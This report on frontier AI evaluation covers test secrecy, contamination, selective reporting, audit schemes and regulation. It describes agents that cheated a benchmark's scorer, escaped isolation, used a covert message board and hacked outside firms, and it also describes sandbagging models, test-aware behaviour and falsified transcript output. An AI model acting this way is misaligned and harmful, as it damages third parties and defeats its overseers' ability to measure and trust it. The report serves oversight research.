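Keeping a test secret protects it from developers, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the test is any good. Bucknall and colleagues found the case for public scrutiny compelling. They suggested that an official body could accredit competent evaluators, and that tests should be only as secret as their subject requires. Accreditation would help, but people would then have to trust the accrediting body's judgement of tests they cannot read.

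MLCommons splits its AILuminate benchmark into public and private halves. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts, and grades are published for every system tested. Readers can see from the public half what kind of questions the benchmark contains, as long as the private half is similar. If a model does much better on the public half, either the halves differ or its developer has prepared for the published prompts.

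Fingerprints would allow a stricter check. The evaluator in the small test could fingerprint each of its 100 requests separately and publish the fingerprints before the test. Afterwards, a public lottery would pick 20 requests for the evaluator to reveal, and anyone could confirm that they matched the published fingerprints. If ten of the 100 requests were faulty, the sample would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. The evaluator would have to replace the revealed requests before its next test. For requests too dangerous to reveal, an expert with security clearance could read the sample and publish a judgement.

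AVERI and Google could also have published a score for Gemini, with its margin of error, without revealing any of the prompts or weights.

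## How tests are gamed by developers and by models

Keeping questions secret stops a developer from training its model on them. But developers can get favourable scores in other ways, and models can produce misleading scores without anyone at the company intending it.

### How developers can game a test

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data, which can happen by accident. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A near-perfect score can also mean that the test is too easy for current models, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

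A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous ability looks more dangerous than it is, which no developer wants. On a test of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination makes it look safer than it is. For example, if a model refuses 99 percent of a test's published requests but only 85 percent of new requests on the same subjects, the published test understates its harmful answers by 14 per 100 requests. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for contamination in tests of refusal, honesty and similar behaviour.

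A developer can tune a model to a test without using its questions. Engineers who know that a test consists of short, blunt requests can write thousands of similar ones and train the model to refuse them. The score improves, but the model may behave no better in longer or less direct conversations.

The model tested may differ from the one people use, even when the weights are identical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure while working on cybersecurity tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. A developer that published only the lower figure would describe its product accurately but omit how the same model behaves without those protections, which is how its own researchers might run it.

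Weak elicitation is hard to prove because no developer can show that it tried everything. A company that wants a low score can stop early or reuse prompts it wrote for an older model. A company may also reuse old prompts without intending to lower the score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that prompts chosen for drawing out an ability well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

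### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose a model can complete 30 percent of dangerous tasks of a certain kind, and its developer has promised extra safeguards if the score reaches 27 percent. Each run of the test uses 200 new tasks, so scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A single run would therefore fall below 27 percent about 16 percent of the time.

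If the developer does ten independent runs and publishes only the lowest score, the published score will average about 25 percent, because the lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. At least one of the ten runs will fall below the threshold about 82 percent of the time (1 − 0.84^10), while the average of all ten will do so only about 0.2 percent of the time.

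The published score would be genuine, and a reader who checked every transcript from that run would find nothing wrong. A confidence interval would help a little, because for 50 successes in 200 tasks it runs from about 20 to 31 percent, which just includes the true rate. But a reader can't correct for the selection without knowing that the other nine runs exist.

A developer can select runs this way without meaning to. If a team checks every surprisingly high score for technical faults but accepts every low one, it will discard more high scores than low ones. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it followed up on only the survey answers that implied more risk.

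### OpenAI's agents and the ExploitGym test

Models can game a test by exploiting the way it is scored. The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But the agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and they broke into outside systems looking for a way to pass.

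Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI describes the Modal break-in as an attack on an application that a Modal customer was running there.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI's first account, published on July 21, had described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026).

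Many of the agents had already obtained the right string by cheating. They had also consulted the benchmark's public paper and code, and expected the scorer to reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the string was obtained. According to OpenAI, none of this activity improved the score, so a report that gave only the score would have shown nothing unusual.

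Broken tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Such tasks leave a persistent agent with no legitimate way to succeed, as the dead servers did in the invented break-in test.

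OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common before the test, during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded this cheating.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could fail it on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch this. One team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. The team trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so that the researchers could confirm the hidden ability afterwards. The other three kept their full ability, but the team could give them odd habits to confuse investigators.

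A second team had to work out which of the five models were underperforming. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

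Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question did recover the hidden ability, returning every underperforming model to full performance. However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

Suppose the model in the break-in test goes from six successes to 15 after its developer trains it on one solved network. It may have been failing on purpose before, or it may have needed an example. The difference hardly matters for a release decision, because 15 is the better estimate of what the model can do either way. It matters more for the developer's other evidence, since a model that failed one test on purpose may have done the same in others.

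Real sandbagging may be harder to remove than this. Taylor and colleagues note that the first team had trained the sandbagging in directly, and that a model which underperformed because of its own goals might resist the method. Their tests also had clear right answers, and the solved examples came from a stronger model. Evaluators of the most capable model would have no stronger model to use, so people would have to write the solutions, which may be impossible for the hardest tasks.

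### Evaluation awareness

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could recognise a test, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model which transcripts came from tests, using the questions that worked best for that model. Given one transcript of each kind, the models could pick out the test between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

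The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models notice in practice. Every model that judged the transcripts also found those written by Claude models more like real use, and the mix of transcripts could change which model ranked highest.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, evaluators can mistake an improvement in its ability to recognise tests for an improvement in safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it takes to be real and 2 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of a test's scenarios, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 11 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of them, they will measure 3.8 percent, though its behaviour in real use has not changed.

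The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes the clearest positive result, which comes from a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it secretly broke the rules. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

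Studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) link stated awareness of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on models' behaviour. Awareness can also make a model look worse. Abdelnabi and Salem observe in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake.

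Some of this disagreement may come from studying only what models write. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with a 0.8 percent rate of stated awareness. An experiment that edits only the written reasoning could leave unstated awareness in place and so underestimate its effect.

Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every score. They have to measure the effect separately for each model and test, or admit they don't know it. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

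### Defences and their limits

#### Fresh and hidden questions

New questions are the simplest defence against contamination. If a model's refusal rate fell from 99 percent on the old requests to 85 percent on 100 new ones, the drop would be too large to blame on chance. But good questions take a lot of work to write, and a model that recognises tests will still recognise a new question that looks like one.

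Evaluators can reuse questions that they keep hidden, but the developer learns a little from every score it receives. Suppose a developer that never sees the questions submits ten versions of its model, all with a true rate of 30 percent, and releases the one with the lowest score. If each version gets its own 200 tasks, the published score will average about 25 percent, the same as if the developer had picked the lowest of ten runs. Evaluators should limit the number of submissions and retest the chosen version on questions they have not used before.

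#### Advance registration

An evaluator or developer can register a test publicly before running it, stating the model version, number of runs, budget, scoring rules and threshold. The final report then has to account for every registered run. If the developer in the example had registered the average of ten runs, it could not have published the lowest result instead.

Registration does not improve a bad method, and a developer that already has the questions could run them privately and register the test once it knows the result. Registration therefore works best when an outsider holds the questions. A developer can also learn from a detailed public plan what to prepare for. The evaluator can avoid this by first publishing only a fingerprint of the plan, as in a blind test, and releasing the plan itself with the results.

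#### Surprise tests

After a model is released, an evaluator can repeat a test through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. A large difference from the official result would suggest that the developer had supplied an unusually cautious version for the official test. If each test used 200 separate tasks and the true rate was about 30 percent, the two scores would have to differ by about nine percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

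This doesn't work for a model that the public cannot use yet. To test an internal model without warning, evaluators would need permanent access and the right to choose the date and version. Even if the company doesn't know about a test in advance, the model may still detect that it is being tested.

#### Independent elicitation

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to stop testing early. They can write prompts for the particular model, raise the budget until the score levels off, and train the model on a few solved examples. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the training was what worked against sandbagging, but training on examples from other kinds of test did not help. An evaluator therefore needs solved examples of the dangerous task itself and permission to train the model. Apollo Research wants evaluators' minimum access to include this permission, the model's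 raw reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards.

#### Transcript review

Reading transcripts can reveal cheating that doesn't show up in a score. OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The investigation at OpenAI also exposed problems with transcripts. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were each extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false output that the agents under investigation had produced on purpose. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher who took part, wrote in a summary that the false entries the investigators saw were all trials that were easy to notice, and that the agents seldom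 seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were usually trying to get past the automated scorer. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as carefully as security-critical systems.

Someone who reads an accurate transcript of a model's reasoning can still miss that its behaviour depends on awareness of being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of being tested remained. The habit was still 7 percentage points more common in tests. In a smaller model, the gap after the same treatment was 65 points.

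#### Access to a model's internals

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can look for awareness of being tested that the model does not put into words. They can also suppress the activity linked to this awareness and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed it in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

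These methods can also give misleading results. In the sandbagging experiment, a detector that looked for internal signs of deception correctly flagged one underperforming model but also wrongly flagged honest ones. Suppressing part of a model's activity may change more than its awareness of the test, so the extra misbehaviour it produces is not always what users would see.

Outsiders usually can't try these methods. Apollo Research proposes that a developer which suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests should give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. Apollo would benefit from that access, but the case for it is strong, because an evaluator without the tool would repeat the developer's test under conditions the developer itself considered inadequate.

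### What to publish, and when

Critics need to see a test to find its faults, but developers and models can learn from anything the critics can read. In the ExploitGym case, the agents used the benchmark's public paper and code to reason about how to get past the scorer. But if OpenAI had published a list of the tasks that no model had solved, outsiders might have recognised some of them as impossible before the agents spent days on them.

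Hiding the details of the scorer would not have been a reliable defence. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test. If they had known that the scoring did not include the check they feared, they could have inflated their score by submitting the strings they had obtained by cheating. Better isolation, monitoring and scoring would have protected the test whatever the agents had read.

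For large sets of questions, a good compromise is to publish a test's methods and retired questions while keeping the live questions secret. If an evaluator with 1,000 questions retired and replaced 200 each year, critics could examine a fifth of the test every year, and developers could not train on the live questions. A lottery should pick the questions to reveal, as in a blind test.

If critics see test questions only after they are retired, they might not find a serious fault until a year or more after a developer has relied on the test to release a model. A few outside critics should therefore see the questions still in use, in confidence. Retiring questions is also less practical for small, expensive tests. An evaluator with 40 simulated networks would have to build and check eight new ones a year to retire a fifth of them.

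Developers can also learn from retired questions what style of question to expect, and later models may learn from them what tests look like. Evaluators can reduce this problem by varying the format of new questions as well as their content, though that makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Evaluators should also delay publishing some details of a test's methods. The scoring program and the exact layout of the test environment could help a model cheat, so evaluators could show them to confidential reviewers straight away and publish them when they retire that version of the test.

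Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report how easily models can recognise each test. This would help readers interpret a good score without revealing any of the questions. In the example with the two versions of a model, the later version recognised 90 percent of the scenarios, so the fall from 11 to 3.8 percent may not be progress.

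## Who would run the reviews, and who must act on them

Suppose the developer reports six successes in the 40 simulated break-ins, below its own danger threshold of eight. An outside reviewer then reruns them with ten times the budget and counts 14. Under most current arrangements, the reviewer can publish this result, subject to redactions, and the developer decides whether to add safeguards, dispute the new test or keep selling the model unchanged.

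Several proposals and a few laws would change this. They differ in who appoints and pays the reviewer, whether all developers face the same tests, what the public sees, who can object, and what happens after a bad result.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. The fullest account of its wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

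1. internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

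The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord requires the outside auditor to assess only whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Suppose a developer plans to test each new model on the 40 networks with 10 million tokens and release it if the score is below eight. An auditor could confirm that the developer followed this procedure without asking whether it measures the danger. A company is free to give its auditor a wider task.

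The accord also sets no common tests, does not require the auditor's findings to be published, and gives outsiders no procedure for objecting. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, but the public will know only what each company chooses to tell it.

The accord's signatories also left open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and a company could later hire a firm that helped design its controls to judge them. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent checks of their own work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules about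 who can offer them, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions unanswered.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies already took some of the promised measures or had promised them before. It also quoted several sceptics, including Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, who thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

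Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for its independent board committee to meet to review compliance.

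These commitments remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline and still have no audit findings to discuss at its board meeting if it signed a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve and held the meeting a month later.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) covers much of what the accord leaves undefined. It proposes that private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in Google DeepMind's double-blind test. His many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are obvious candidates to do such audits.

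An audit under this proposal covers the whole company and looks at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

"Independent audit" can describe anything from a week with a company's documents to months inside its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The examples in this table apply the levels to the invented break-in test.

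| Level | What the auditor can establish | Example | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Reads the transcripts and finds the two shortcuts, but assumes the transcripts are complete | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Interviews engineers and searches internal records for dropped runs | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
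| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks, with fewer assumptions | Checks independently that the records are complete | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Could rule out forged transcripts or a substituted model | Not yet feasible |

The levels make a clean result easier to interpret. If a developer deletes the records of its two worst runs, an auditor who assumes the remaining records are complete will write the same report as if those runs had never happened. METR's November review of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it covered only one danger.

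Audits also go out of date, because a company can change its model, filters or monitoring within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as governance, start a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

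The proposal is less settled on payment. Its safeguards include disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not insist on a particular method.

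They also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI version would be a nonprofit. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

This gives the auditor a strong reason to do good work, but the developer has a weaker reason to act on the findings. The developer's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. For the model that scored 14 out of 40, the main pressure would come from insurers and government buyers, who could refuse to cover or buy it. That pressure may be enough to make a company act if it sells mostly to governments and banks, but it would have little effect on a model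 that a company uses only internally.

### Bodies with power over developers

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the AI industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Such a body could set the same tests for every developer, and no developer would pay its reviewer directly. FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers in the United States, is a similar body. Brokerage firms fund it, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine brokers or expel them from the business.

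A standards body without similar powers could only announce that a model had failed. Even if it had those powers, its funders would have an interest in easy standards. For example, they might agree to limit tests to 10 million tokens because all of their models look safe at that budget. The federal overseer would need enough technical staff to notice such choices.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours an agency that could block releases. With such an agency, the result of 14 out of 40 would have a direct consequence even if the developer disagreed with it.

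But a bad test does more harm when its result can block a model. Suppose the agency blocks any model that succeeds on eight or more of the 40 networks, because it considers a true success rate of 20 percent dangerous. A model with a true rate of 15 percent would be blocked by chance about 24 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 25 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time. The agency would need many more tasks, or a rule requiring further testing when a score is near the threshold. Developers would also need a way to appeal, and outsiders should be able to challenge an approval on the same terms.

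The proposed FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification, which suits claims specific enough to be proved false. For example, a verifier can establish whether a developer ran all 40 tasks in a test, kept the results of every run and applied the threshold it had announced. A verifier can check little if the developer promises only to keep risk "acceptable", so a law that relies on verification also has to specify what developers must claim.

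#### A government test that cannot stop a release

A middle course is to require a government institute to test every new model but give it no power to block release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, would evaluate each model before release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

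The effect of that requirement would depend on how many models CAISI could evaluate. If five developers each submitted four models a year and CAISI had the staff for 12 full evaluations, eight of the 20 models would be released without one. This could happen even if no developer behaved badly, because competitors tend to launch their models at about the same time.

The framework also assumes that a market of private assessors will develop where none exists. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five leading developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent. It sees legal liability for severe harm as the fallback if the other measures fail, provided the law does not give developers a blanket exemption.

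CAISI is poorly equipped for such a role. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million, roughly matching its British counterpart's.

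More money would not resolve doubts about CAISSI's independence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring it more influence and funding. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

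A government institute doesn't rely on developers for fees or contracts, but it does depend on the government of the day. An administration that wants its AI industry to win a race with China has reason to dislike unfavorable findings. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would reduce that pressure. CAISI has no permanent director and currently has no public reports.

Secrecy extends beyond test results. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies to discuss how to regulate frontier models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Developers who haven't seen the rules can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies them evenly.

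An American agency with real powers would need an act of Congress. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Trump has signed an executive order on testing models before release, and Anthropic and Microsoft's president welcomed it. Senator Ted Cruz responded that it was now Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk. But Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball said Congress was at an impasse.

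### What the law already requires

The strongest rules now in force are in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which most of the leading companies have signed. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

Signatories must bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to testing a model themselves, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. A developer can also skip the evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

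Both exceptions are reasonable, but developers could come to use them more broadly. The developer first judges whether its new model is "similarly safe", which is often the question an outsider should examine. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a developer that offers them unattractive terms might truthfully report that it had found none.

The European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's full report on each model. The public gets a summary only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against its developer under the EU AI Act, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a danger.

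The Commission can also demand information, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The reviewer who counted 14 successes could therefore send the result to someone with authority over the developer. But the EU has no rule that a release must wait for an evaluator's approval.

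In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest on audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, will make outside scrutiny mandatory rather than voluntary by requiring large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. But a yearly audit is better suited to a company's procedures than to its models, because a developer may release and replace several models between audits. Krywko describes the same problem with evaluation methods in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*: they are changing more slowly than the systems they evaluate.

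The table compares the accord, the European rules and the audit proposal.

| | White House accord | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | The developer hires its own auditor | The developer appoints outside evaluators; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Standard terms limit shopping for auditors; payment is still an open question |
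| Are tests uniform? | No, though companies will meet to update standards | No common set, but methods must be state of the art | The process is standard, and auditors choose the methods |
| What the public sees | Whatever the company chooses | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A summary or redacted report that states the level of assurance |
| Who may object | No procedure for outsiders | Companies that build on the model can complain; a scientific panel can raise an alert | The developer can correct factual errors |
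| What follows a bad result | The board committee is to see that problems are fixed | Possible fines, restrictions or recall | Pressure from insurers and buyers, and in some cases regulators |

None of the three schemes sets a single test for every developer. A body like the one Hassabis proposed could set one, and any of the schemes could use its tests.

### How companies have responded to outside findings

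All of these designs assume that someone will act on what reviewers find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues that Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, examines how often this has happened.

Researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that tests of an identifiable model or developer had revealed something that would count as a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

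For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. In 154 cases, or 86 percent, they found no such response. They could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

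Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious warnings counted as having no response. A developer counts as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. There is good reason to think this happens, since Anthropic corrected parts of its risk reports after private exchanges with METR. Some models may also have been replaced before the findings came out.

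Even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 would remain, or 43 percent of all the significant findings. Quiet repairs also leave the evaluator unaware that there is something to retest, and they keep other developers with the same weakness from learning how to fix it.

Casper and colleagues concluded that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. This is a sensible inference from how other industries work, but the study can't show how much such procedures would raise AI developers' response rate, because hardly any developer has been subject to them.

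### Do evaluations help if nobody has to act?

Gabriel Alfour, who has worked with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations make sense only if the law requires outside audits and requires action when the results are alarming. When he wrote, he saw no such law, and he knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model before release. He thinks that under these conditions evaluations do more harm than good, and that they have drawn people and money away from campaigning for the laws that would make them useful.

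His other main objection is about the burden of proof. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Alfour thinks developers should therefore have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. He thinks evaluations reverse this burden, because companies may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. He also doubts that evaluators are independent, because they rely on companies for access and the two groups have social ties.

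The first claim is now too strong, because the EU requires outside evaluation and can order a model off the market, and Illinois will require audits. But the Belfer figures support the worry behind the claim, since they show only one case of binding action in more than three years.

Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators already have methods, staff and experience with several developers, a law only has to make their work compulsory. The demand for proof of safety faces a similar problem, because whoever judged the proof would need much the same skills and access as today's evaluators.

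They also argue that imperfect evidence still improves decisions. A simple calculation shows when it does. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it without extra safeguards will cause $100 million of damage. The safeguards cost $30 million and prevent all of the damage. With no further evidence, the expected damage is $20 million, so releasing the model without the safeguards is cheaper on average.

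A mediocre test that raises the alarm for 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones would raise it 22 percent of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 64 percent, so the safeguards are clearly worth buying. If the decision-maker buys them after every alarm and not otherwise, the expected cost falls from $20 million to $12.6 million, even though the test misses 30 percent of dangerous models.

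The $7.4 million saving comes entirely from acting on the alarm. If the decision-maker releases the model unchanged whatever the test finds, the expected cost is still $20 million, plus the cost of the test.

Who bears the damage also matters. Suppose the developer would pay for only a fifth of it and the public would bear the rest. After an alarm, the developer's own expected loss would be about $13 million, less than the price of the safeguards. A developer that considered only its own costs would not buy the safeguards, even if it fully believed the test result. It would buy them only if it expected to bear at least 47 percent of the damage. This is the practical case for liability, and the reason better tests alone may not change what companies do.

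So the reply is persuasive for people who will bear the harm or have to answer for it, such as a bank choosing a model or a government deciding whether to write a law. It is less persuasive for the developer. Developers sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI did with a new one over safety concerns the day before the accord, but that was the company's own choice.

Alfour's concern about false reassurance also still holds under this calculation. A clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Anyone who treats that result as proof of safety and removes an existing safeguard may end up worse off than with no test.

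Requiring developers to respond to reviews would help even where nobody is ready to let an agency block releases. When a qualified reviewer reports that a model has crossed the developer's own threshold, the developer could have 30 days to fix the problem, restrict the model or publish its reasons for disagreeing. The reviewer would then test any fix. If they still disagreed, a body that neither of them paid or appointed would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and customers, insurers and courts could rely on its decision. The developer of the model that scored 14 out of 40 could still argue that the larger budget was unrealistic, but it would have to do so publicly within 30 days.
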